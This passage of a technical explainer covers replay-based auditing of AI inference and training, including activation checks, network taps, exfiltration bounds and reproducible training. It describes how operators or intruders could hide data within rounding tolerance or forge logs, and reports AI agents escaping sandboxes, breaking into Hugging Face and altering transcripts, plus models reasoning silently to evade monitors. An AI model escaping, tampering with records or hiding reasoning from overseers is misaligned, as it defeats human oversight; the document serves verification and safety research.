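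The fingerprint covers one request, so it reveals undeclared work elsewhere in the batch only if that work changes the rounding. Batch-invariant kernels make replay easier but remove this clue. Cankaya points out that a rule could require operators to use kernels that depend on the batch, so that the batch size can still be inferred from the numbers.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model generated the text. As *DiFR* explains, an operator can take text from any source, run the declared model over it and record the resulting activations. So the auditor must also check that the model would have produced those tokens with the recorded random seed.

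### Network taps

An operator that controls both the machines and the log could still record a run that never served the user. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes an independent record, made by network taps on the cables that connect a group of the operator's machines to the outside. A tap copies passing data. In this design it hashes the copy without interpreting it, and only the hashes leave the building:

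1. A request enters and the answer leaves over the tapped cable. The tap hashes both, along with everything else on the cable, such as file transfers.
2. A split optical fibre delivers the hashes to the operator and the auditor, so both receive the same ones. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information.
3. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
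4. The operator keeps the traffic and records in the manifest which hashes belong to which request.
5. The auditor later picks some of the hashes. The operator supplies the data behind them to a secure environment, where a replay tests whether the declared run explains that data.

Ordinary network software splits the same data into packets differently from one run to the next, so the operator has to either store the traffic or use networking software that always splits it the same way.

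A tap does not record data that leaves by another route, such as radio signals or the power line. The working paper says such leaks can realistically be kept below kilobits per second, but not stopped completely. It also suggests memory challenges as a second source of evidence. The auditor's device requests random pieces of data that a machine should hold, and times the reply to detect whether the machine had to fetch them from elsewhere.

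Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but the whole design is only a proposal. One part that still needs work is a tamper-resistant filter that removes hidden signals from packet headers and timing. Researchers have built one on a programmable switch, but nobody has yet made the simpler hard-wired version that a treaty would probably require.

### An operator substitutes a cheaper model

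Suppose an operator has promised a large model but runs a small one. A user asks which river flows through Vienna, and the small model answers "The Danube." With the same seed, the large model would have written "Vienna lies on the Danube." The operator can try to hide the substitution in several ways:

| What the operator commits to | Activation hash | Token choice under the seed | Tap record |
|---|---|---|---|
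| The large model's name, with the small model's text and activations | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The large model's name and the small model's text, with activations from running the large model over that text | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A genuine run of the large model, with its own text | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The small model, truthfully declared | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the first case, the auditor runs the large model over "The Danube." and gets different activations. In the second, the activations match, but the large model would have started with "Vienna", not "The". The seed has to be fixed before the answer exists, because the answer is so short that the operator could otherwise try seeds until one produced it. In the third, the log describes a real run and replays perfectly, but the bytes that left the building were "The Danube.", so the tap's hashes don't match the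 logged text.

The last two deceptions save little or no money, because the operator has to run the large model as well. Under exact replay, the second of these requires repeating the slow token-by-token generation, since a quick prefill pass would usually give different bits. An operator might still accept the expense to hide a forbidden model. In the last row, the operator tells the truth, and the auditor only has to compare the hash of the weights with the promised model's hash.

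### Comparing tokens when the bits differ

Bits may not match if the auditor has a different type of GPU, lacks the batch sizes or uses prefill to save time. The auditor then has to decide whether a difference is small enough to be rounding. *DiFR* describes a check that needs only the tokens and the seed. It relies on the way vLLM and many other servers draw tokens: they add a random number to each token's score and choose the highest total. For token *i* with score *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, random number *g<sub>i</sub>* and temperature τ, the total is

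*z<sub>i</sub>* = *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + τ*g<sub>i</sub>*

The seed determines every *g<sub>i</sub>*, so the auditor can compute the same totals. The test measures how far the operator's token falls below the auditor's winner:

δ = max<sub>i</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>* − *z*<sub>claimed</sub>

If the auditor and the operator chose the same token, δ, the gap between the two tokens' scores, is zero. If the auditor's token scores 7.31 and the operator's 7.30, rounding could easily have reversed their order, but a gap of 2.5 needs another explanation. The auditor caps extreme values of δ, averages it over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

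The experiments covered three models in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration. Honest providers and the auditor agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the test detected weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because such small changes often leave more than 95 percent of tokens the same.

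The check worked less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the auditor had to accept results from several GPU types. It failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though giving more weight to rare large gaps restored detection. On the same model, an honest run in the Transformers library differed from vLLM about as much as a run with a compressed cache did. The main analysis left the Transformers run out of the honest baseline, so the auditor partly decides what counts as acceptable noise.

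### Comparing activations

Comparing activations reveals slight differences even when both sides choose the same token. The second check in *DiFR* multiplies an activation vector by a random matrix that both parties know, which compresses thousands of numbers into as few as two. The auditor then measures the distance between the operator's compressed vector and its own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. On matching hardware, less than half a byte per token was enough to detect an 8-bit cache.

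*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier method that uses only the largest activations in the last layer. Small activations often result from two large numbers nearly cancelling, so rounding can change them greatly, while large ones stay nearly the same. The operator stores the positions and values of the largest activations as the coefficients of a polynomial. The auditor recomputes the activations, reads the stored values from the polynomial and checks that the exponents match and the remaining digits are close. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full vectors of Llama-3.1-8B.

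In tests on three models and thousands of texts, TOPLOC detected every changed model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. But *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses smaller changes, such as compressed weights. When an A100 ran Qwen3-30B-A3B and an H200 checked the run, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache reliably, while the random projection needed 7.25.

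### Error bounds for each operation

Yao and colleagues set two error tolerances for each operation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication. The first is the largest rounding error that the floating-point standard permits. They can calculate it, but it is very loose. The second comes from measurements on four types of GPU and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

If a challenger disputes a result, the two sides search for the operation where their results diverge. The operator divides the computation into, say, ten parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger names the first part whose output exceeds the measured limits, and they divide that part again. At ten parts per round, a model with 1,000 operations takes three rounds. Once a single operation remains, a calculation checks whether its result is within the theoretical limit. If it is, a committee recomputes the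 operation and votes using the tighter measured limits.

Yao and colleagues tested whether a dishonest operator could change a model's answer while keeping every operation within its limit. With the measured limits, no attack succeeded and no honest run failed, even when they tripled the limits. With the theoretical limits alone, up to 2.4 percent of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. The system added only 0.3 percent to that model's latency, but it ran in 32-bit arithmetic, while most operators use 16 bits or fewer. It also requires a majority of the committee to be honest.

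### Hidden data within the tolerance

Tolerance checks leave room for the secret messages that Cankaya warns of. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated a limit on how much data could be hidden this way. Their adversary was an intruder who has taken over an operator's server and wants to smuggle out the weights. An operator under audit already has its weights and would be more likely to hide the results of undeclared work, but the same limit applies.

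In their design, a separate server logs every input, output and seed. An isolated machine then recomputes a random selection. If the check would accept any of the tokens in a set *A<sub>t</sub>* at position *t*, the choice can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>|*A<sub>t</sub>*| bits, and the limit for a whole text is

Σ<sub>t</sub> log<sub>2</sub>|*A<sub>t</sub>*|

A position with one acceptable token allows zero bits, and a position with two allows one bit. In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2 percent of positions. Tokens that the check flags as suspicious also count towards the limit, because honest runs produce some of them too.

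On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit came to less than 0.5 percent of the information that the output could otherwise carry. For a one-terabyte model on a server with about a terabyte of traffic a day, this extends the time needed to leak the weights from about one day to more than 200. This is an upper limit on leakage, so a real attack would probably be slower. But 0.5 percent of a terabyte is still 5 gigabytes a day, enough for many short messages. The guarantee also depends on a trustworthy checking machine, a log that nobody can alter and a selection that the attacker can't predict.

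The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. Because the method classifies individual tokens, a rate of 0.01 percent would produce a false alarm in about 6 percent of honest 600-token answers, while a rate of 1 percent would produce one in nearly all of them.

### Checking after every response

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate will eventually produce a false alarm if the auditor keeps checking. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) developed a test that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Counting mismatches alone would be of little use, because 41 to 87 percent of honest responses, depending on the model, contained at least one. Their test also uses the gap between the two highest totals, because rounding seldom changes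 which total is highest when the gap is wide.

The test works like a series of bets against the operator's honesty. Let *A* be 1 if a response contains a mismatch at a gap above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and let *q* be a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest responses. The evidence starts at 1, and after each response the auditor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the response arrives. With *q* = 0.05 and λ = 5, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.75, and one without it by 0.75. If mismatches occur at the honest rate, the average factor is

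0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem from probability then guarantees that it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, the level that triggers the alarm. The full test averages the evidence for seven thresholds. It allows another 0.5 percent for errors in estimating *q*, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to 1 percent.

When the attacker didn't know the random seed, the test detected every simulated leak on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It raised no false alarms in the honest comparison runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also built an alarm from the token classes of Rinberg and colleagues, who had not specified how to combine tokens over time. This alarm sounds at the first token in the most serious class. It missed all of these leaks and went off in nearly every honest run.

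An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the test always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 responses, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, a server writing 1,000 tokens a second could leak a password in seconds and about 330 kilobytes in a day, though a terabyte of weights would take more than 8,000 years. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' test would need recalibrating after a software update or a shift in what users ask.

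### Choosing between exact and approximate matching

Approximate checks suit systems that operators already run. They work even when the auditor's GPUs differ from the operator's or batch records are missing. The auditor can also use prefill, which *DiFR* reports has three to five times the throughput of decoding. These checks are good enough to detect a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model, because evidence accumulates over the many responses affected.

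Exact matching is better against an adversary that needs to pass only a little information. With the seed fixed in advance, it accepts only one token at each position, so the adversary can't pass off hidden data as rounding differences. However, it requires the operator to record every relevant condition or use deterministic kernels.

Another way to get exact matches is to avoid floating-point rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) presents software that runs models with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order, and its results match bit for bit on CPUs and GPUs. In a test on a model that marks out objects in images, the mask matched the floating-point version's at all 65,536 pixels. The reported speedups are measured only against the software's own slow reference version, so they don't show whether it is fast enough for an operator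 to switch.

### Telling a fault from cheating

A replay can fail to match the log because of cheating or a forgotten setting, but also because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or the auditor's software mishandled an unusual case. If every mismatch counted as a violation, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per replay would produce 32 false accusations a day across 3,200 daily replays.

Accidental faults can look like deliberate tampering. *DiFR* mentions a bug at the AI company Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025 and kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A replay would have flagged those answers, even though the cause was an honest mistake.

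The working paper on low-trust verification sets out a different response to each of three failures. If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash from the tap, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the replay gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a false log entry, undeclared work or a technical problem. If the two sides' checking computers disagree, they release no verdict. Each such disagreement can pass one bit of secret information to the auditor, and someone could trigger them on purpose, so the parties agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

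The pattern of errors should help an investigation. Where the results first diverge, a flipped bit typically changes one number, while different weights change nearly all of them. Random faults should also be rare and spread over many requests, while a wrong setting or a substituted model affects every request run with it. These patterns don't show whether a wrong setting was careless or deliberate. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for trials before deployment to learn which false alarms are common, and for an agreed procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the parties can settle the cause. It leaves the design of that procedure open, as a partly political question.

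## Replaying training and fine-tuning

A finished model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so an auditor can replay one conversation without replaying most of the earlier ones. During training, each step changes the weights that the next step starts from, so an auditor who wants to replay step 50,000 needs the exact result of step 49,999. Training also involves more sums whose order can vary than running the finished model does.

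### One training step

A training step begins with a forward pass over a batch of text, often several million tokens. The software then computes the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual next tokens. A backward pass works through the layers in reverse to find the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The batch is too big for one GPU, so each GPU computes a gradient for its share, and the machines add these up over the network. Finally, the optimizer updates the weights using the new gradient and running averages of earlier ones.

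If *S<sub>i</sub>* is the complete state after step *i* and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the batch, then

*S<sub>i</sub>* = *T*(*S*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *x<sub>i</sub>*)

where *T* is the whole procedure. The state includes the weights, the optimizer's averages, the random number generator, and the run's position in the data and in the schedule that sets the size of the updates. *ReplayAudit* warns that a saved copy of the weights alone is not enough, because the missing parts affect every later step.

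A rounding difference in one training step affects every later step. Yang and colleagues note that two training runs that differ only in such tiny effects produce meaningfully different models, and that a retrained model can fail on examples the original got right.

Atomic additions are rare in a forward pass but common in the backward pass. In attention, for instance, many GPU cores add to the gradient of the same key or value. *DeepSeek-V4* describes giving each core its own buffer and then adding the buffers in a fixed order. In mixture-of-experts layers, data that several GPUs send to the same buffer can arrive in a varying order, so DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens beforehand. DeepSeek calls the overhead of its deterministic kernels minimal but gives no figure. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent, and presents a schedule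 that makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

Some companies accept these drawbacks because repeatable training makes faults easier to find. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe a system at ByteDance that compares two training runs bit by bit and reports the first operation where they differ. It has diagnosed more than twenty production problems, including silent hardware errors, and cut debugging time from days to minutes.

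### Checkpoints and intervals

Training software regularly saves the full state in a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. An auditor can load one of these checkpoints, rerun the steps up to the next one with the recorded batches, and compare the result with the hash the operator committed to. The auditor can check each interval separately, in any order.

Checkpoints are much larger than the weights. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes computing benchmarks, puts the checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights at 105 gigabytes, including 90 gigabytes of optimizer data. For a model with a trillion weights, it gives 15 terabytes, while slides from OpenSFS (2026) give 18 terabytes for the same benchmark. Lockwood's *storage for LLM training* gives a rule of thumb of 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights.

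MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 100,000 chips fails so often that it should save a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes. For recovery, the operator needs only the latest ones, but an auditor needs old ones too. For a 90-day run of a trillion-weight model on such a cluster, the choice looks roughly like this:

| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Work to replay one interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, one every 1.5 minutes | 1.3 exabytes | 2,500 chip-hours |
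| One an hour | 32 petabytes | 100,000 chip-hours |
| One a day | 1.4 petabytes | 2.4 million chip-hours |

Saving one checkpoint an hour seems affordable for a company that can pay for the cluster, but replaying the interval between two checkpoints would still occupy thousands of chips for a day or more.

Replaying an interval successfully shows only that the operator computed it correctly from its starting state. If the operator tampered with the weights at step 1,000, every later step can still be a correct continuation of the tampered model. An auditor who wants to certify the final weights therefore has to check every interval or accept some chance of missing the one with the tampering.

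### OPEN-1B

Publishing everything about a model's training doesn't make the training repeatable. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) points out that a release can disclose all 17 components of the Linux Foundation's openness framework, meeting its highest tier, and still not let anyone rebuild identical weights.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Gensyn trained to close this gap. The model has 1.61 billion weights and learned from 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, on six machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Gensyn wanted anyone to be able to replay the training exactly on other hardware, including ordinary processors and Apple computers. This required a fixed order at three levels.

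- **Arithmetic within a chip.** Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every type of hardware. It never merges a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, so every chip rounds the pair in the same way. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes all other hardware do the same. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, because different chips turn the same seed into different sequences.
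- **Data.** The seed and the list of source files determine a single sequence of text windows. Changing the number of GPUs changes only which GPU loads a window. For example, window 60 goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of eight, but the same training step uses it in both cases.
- **Communication.** Within a machine, the software adds the eight GPUs' gradients in ascending order. It then combines the totals from the six machines as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).

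To replay a step, one computer does the work of all 48 GPUs, one after another. In the main phase of training, each GPU processed six small batches per step. The computer processes the first GPU's six batches, adds up their gradients, and moves on to the next GPU. After every eighth GPU, it has the total for one machine, which it combines with the others in the order above. It needs to hold only a few partial sums at a time and can move some of them to disk. It then updates the weights and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

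Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. To check step 12,345, an auditor therefore has to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay 45 steps. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes per step in the main phase, or roughly a day for 100 steps. One H100 would need more than two years for the whole run, but 810 of them, each replaying the interval between two checkpoints, could finish in a day or two. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among volunteers this way.

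Technical problems interrupted the run several times. After each restart, the team compared the hashes of repeated steps with those from before the interruption. This tested the method on the original cluster, where matching the earlier results is easier than on a different kind of chip.

Being able to check every step matters most for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. An attacker can plant one with a small number of training examples. If the tampering affected three of the 810 intervals and volunteers checked a random tenth of them, they would have only about a 27 percent chance of finding it. A complete replay would show that the training used only the published data, though it wouldn't show that the data is harmless.

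### The price of OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised training with PyTorch. This estimate excludes hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for PyTorch, which makes PyTorch 6.7 times as fast. The run took 27.8 days of computing and could have taken about four with PyTorch.

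RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine when both used 16-bit numbers. The team therefore did most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit integers, which are faster but less precise, and the model's loss ended about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit run on the same data. Much of the hashing overhead should be avoidable, because the software copied the data to the main processor before hashing it, and Gensyn plans to compute the hashes on the GPUs instead.

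Storage was a smaller problem. Each weight takes two bytes, and the optimizer's two averages for that weight take four bytes each, so a checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes. All 810 checkpoints total roughly 13 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Saving the state at every step would have taken 1.3 petabytes.

RepOps is proprietary, according to the report, so an auditor who doesn't want to rely on Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's claims may have to write an independent version.

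### Sealed records of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is easier to replay because it is shorter and often changes far fewer numbers. *ReplayAudit* uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Its setting is commercial: a client pays a provider to adapt a model and wants to know whether the provider did the work. The audit proceeds as follows:

1. The two sides fix the base model, data and settings in advance.
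2. At each step the provider commits to a record of the batch, the state before and after, the loss and the size of the weight update. Every few steps it also saves the full state.
3. When training ends, the provider seals the records, so that it can't change them later.
4. Only then does a random draw determine which steps the auditor will check.
5. For each selected step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and replays the steps up to the selected one, comparing every bit of the state.

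In the main test, a model with 7 billion weights trained for 100 steps with three planted violations. The provider reported a false loss at step 19 and a false update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The draw selected ten steps to check, including 35 and 51. The auditor's program stopped at step 35, where the record gave an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. It had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds; the training had taken 363 seconds. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 exposed the other two violations.

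Further experiments tested whether honest runs replay exactly on matching hardware and software. All 2,100 steps did:

| Model | Steps replayed | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 900 | 3.47 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 900 | 3.80 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 300 | 5.48 seconds |

Replaying a step took about as long as running it the first time. Loading a checkpoint took a tenth of a second because the trained part of the model is small. On the 7-billion-weight model, the full system made the provider's training 13 to 50 percent slower, with longer texts slowed the most. Deterministic arithmetic caused most of this slowdown, while hashing and record-keeping added less than one percentage point.

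Random checks easily miss a few bad steps. Ten samples from a run of 200 steps have a 5 percent chance of including a single bad step, and a 23 percent chance of including at least one of five. *ReplayAudit* therefore directs most of the checks to steps with unusual losses or update sizes. To have a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one of five steps with a falsified learning rate (the setting that scales each update), the auditor needed 12 samples instead of 37, which halved the audit time. For skipped updates, the method did worse than random selection and took 38 percent longer.

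These sample sizes come from runs in which the experimenters knew where the violations were. A real auditor wouldn't know, and a dishonest provider could report smooth, ordinary values to keep its bad steps out of the suspicious group. Replay would expose the false values, but only at the steps the auditor selects.

### What an incomplete record lets through

A replay can succeed even though the provider broke the agreement, if the record doesn't tie down everything that matters. *ReplayAudit* reports three such failures, alongside an experiment on a two-layer toy model:

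| Missing from the record | What the audit then fails to notice |
|---|---|
| The fingerprint of the agreed settings and base model | The provider started from a different model |
| The hash of each batch | The provider trained on data outside the agreed set |
| The hash of the checkpoint | The provider forged a checkpoint in the last stretch of training |

In each case the provider's arithmetic can be correct even though it was done on the wrong model, data or starting point. An earlier version of the checking program had a related weakness. It didn't replay the whole interval since the last checkpoint, and it accepted two forged records that the current version rejects.

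### Fine-tuning a model the client cannot see

*ReplayAudit* requires the auditor to see the model and the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which the provider won't show the client any weights, as with most commercial models. Its system, AFTune, lets the client check the work through a trusted execution environment, which is hardware on the provider's side that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. The environment reports only the verdict.

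Such environments often have too little memory to hold a whole model during training, so AFTune divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The provider saves the activations and gradients that cross each block's borders, along with the weights and optimizer data at its start and end, and sends the client their hashes. The client later picks blocks at random, and the isolated hardware recomputes each one from its saved inputs and compares the results with the saved outputs. Neighbouring blocks share the saved values at their border, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct.

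For Qwen3-14B, blocks of four layers and 16 steps slowed training by 11 percent, and checking one block took about two minutes. Blocks of two layers and four steps took 30 seconds each to check but slowed training by 28 percent. The larger blocks required 179 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a fine-tuning run on 100,000 examples would need almost 9 terabytes, about two thirds of the storage used by the checkpoints from OPEN-1B's entire training.

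AFTune needs exact replay only when the provider saves few checkpoints and has to reconstruct the missing ones. These must match the originals bit for bit, or their hashes will differ. Because the check itself runs on isolated hardware, an ordinary processor with different rounding, it accepts small differences. Jin and colleagues found that when they applied the same method to a finished model's answers in BF16, the permitted error was large enough for an attacker to exploit. With 32-bit numbers, the permitted error was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller.

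### Frontier-size training

DeepSeek's training software suggests that deterministic training is feasible for models with more than a trillion weights. But DeepSeek built the software for its own engineers, and a company's ability to repeat its own training steps doesn't show that an outsider could repeat them. The published audits that outsiders could repeat involve models of at most 14 billion weights, and for the larger of these models, only a small added part was being trained. Gensyn also wanted people to check its work, and *ReplayAudit* describes an experiment in which one team controlled both sides of the audit.

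OPEN-1B's method of replaying a step on one computer would also be hard to extend to much larger models. A trillion-weight model has about 600 times as many weights as OPEN-1B, and its training state would fill the memory of roughly 190 H100s. A single machine could keep most of that state on disk, but would then spend much of its time moving data. An auditor would more realistically need its own cluster.

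Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model generates some of its own training text. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page explains how to combine deterministic generation with deterministic training so that the whole experiment repeats exactly. Its example uses a model with only 0.5 billion weights. An auditor could avoid regenerating the text if the operator logged it, but would have to check separately that the model wrote it.

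Replay also cannot find a training run that the operator never declared. Shavit proposed random chip inspections to find such runs. Exact replay would remove the leeway that his scheme had to allow for hardware noise.

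## What an auditor can learn from replayed activations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that their report does not mention activations. The agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Nobody could query the main model afterwards, because OpenAI said it was not available even to its own researchers.

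If OpenAI had kept the weights and a token log that the agents could not reach, investigators could have found the edits by comparing the transcripts with the log. A replay would then have recovered the activations behind each of the agents' decisions. Those activations may not have been needed to prevent the break-in. OpenAI says its monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day earlier if it had been running.

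### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators use other models to check that text for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The transcript of such a run contains only the question and the answer, and the work between them exists only in the activations.

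The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason silently to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also reports that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how well one can monitor a model, but expects written reasoning to become less useful as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes the same change at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

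### Tools for reading activations

The logit lens takes a vector *h* from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

*z* = *W*<sub>out</sub> · LN(*h*) + *b*

LN is the model's final normalisation, *W*<sub>out</sub> and *b* are the numbers that normally produce the output scores, and *z* contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model wrote "Danube" and that word already had the highest score at layer 50 of 80, the answer had formed by then. Desai and colleagues applied the lens to every layer of models with up to 70 billion weights. The lens can be inaccurate at intermediate layers, which may represent information differently from the last one, so a later version called the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.

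A probe tests for one property, such as whether the model is cheating. Researchers collect activations from runs with and without the property and fit a weight to each number in the vector. The probe then computes a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

and reports the property if *s* is above a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it.

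A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder allows a more open-ended search by learning a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewriting each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presented a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation, which should leave an investigator with far fewer readings to review.

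Probes need labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders need a large stock of activations to learn from. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoid this extra training by using the model's own neurons. Each neuron in the feed-forward half of a block adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They also helped reveal that most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it, which a transcript would not show.

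Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) translate a model's activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. But training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description can contain invented details.

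All of these methods can pick up information that the model holds but never uses. To find out whether it matters, an auditor can change an activation during the replay and see what follows. One common method takes the difference between the activations in two contrasting situations, scales it to length one to get a direction *v*, and adds a multiple of it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Desai and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, and the answers shifted steadily as α grew. The paper is rough in places (the caption of a table of speeds still has a reminder to replace dummy values), so the size of the effect needs confirmation. Suppose an agent under investigation misbehaved and a probe suggests it believed it was in a test. If weakening the probe's direction makes the agent behave properly, the belief probably contributed to the misbehavior.

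### New tools for old runs

Runs should be kept replayable because interpretability tools improve quickly. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers by averaging, over many places in many texts, how small changes in those layers affect later ones. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The new lens is still a single matrix per layer, so an auditor who had examined a run with the old lens could replay the run and swap the matrices.

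Saved activations would be less useful for this than replay, even if an operator could afford to store them. A new tool may need a layer that nobody saved, and researchers first have to fit the tool to the model. Both halves of an NLA, for instance, start as copies of the model under study. The archived weights used for replay also let researchers build tools for a model long after it is retired.

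### Branching a run

An auditor can stop a replay at any step, change something and let the model continue. *Causal Agent Replay* uses this method to find the step that caused a bad outcome. In its example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision. Language models that try to identify the responsible step by reading transcripts are right only about 14 percent of the time on one benchmark.

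The branching method works as follows:

1. Keep every step before step *k* as it was.
2. Let the model choose step *k* again from the same state and continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the run still ends badly.
4. Do the same for every other step.

Redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones. Even the harmless order lookup seems to matter, because redoing it makes the model repeat the decision that follows. The method therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still measurably changes the outcome, which in the refund example is the decision.

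Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run ends badly only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the model redoes it. Redoing both reduces the failure rate from 100 to 9 percent, a total effect of 0.91. Starting again at A has this full effect, and starting again at B has an effect of 0.70, so the two add up to far too much. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages A's effect when B stays fixed (1 − 0.30 = 0.70) and when the model redoes B (0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21):

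½ (0.70 + 0.21) = 0.455

B gets the same share. In a simulation with this total effect, the software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. The published accuracy checks all use simulations with a known cause, so they don't show how well the method works on real agents.

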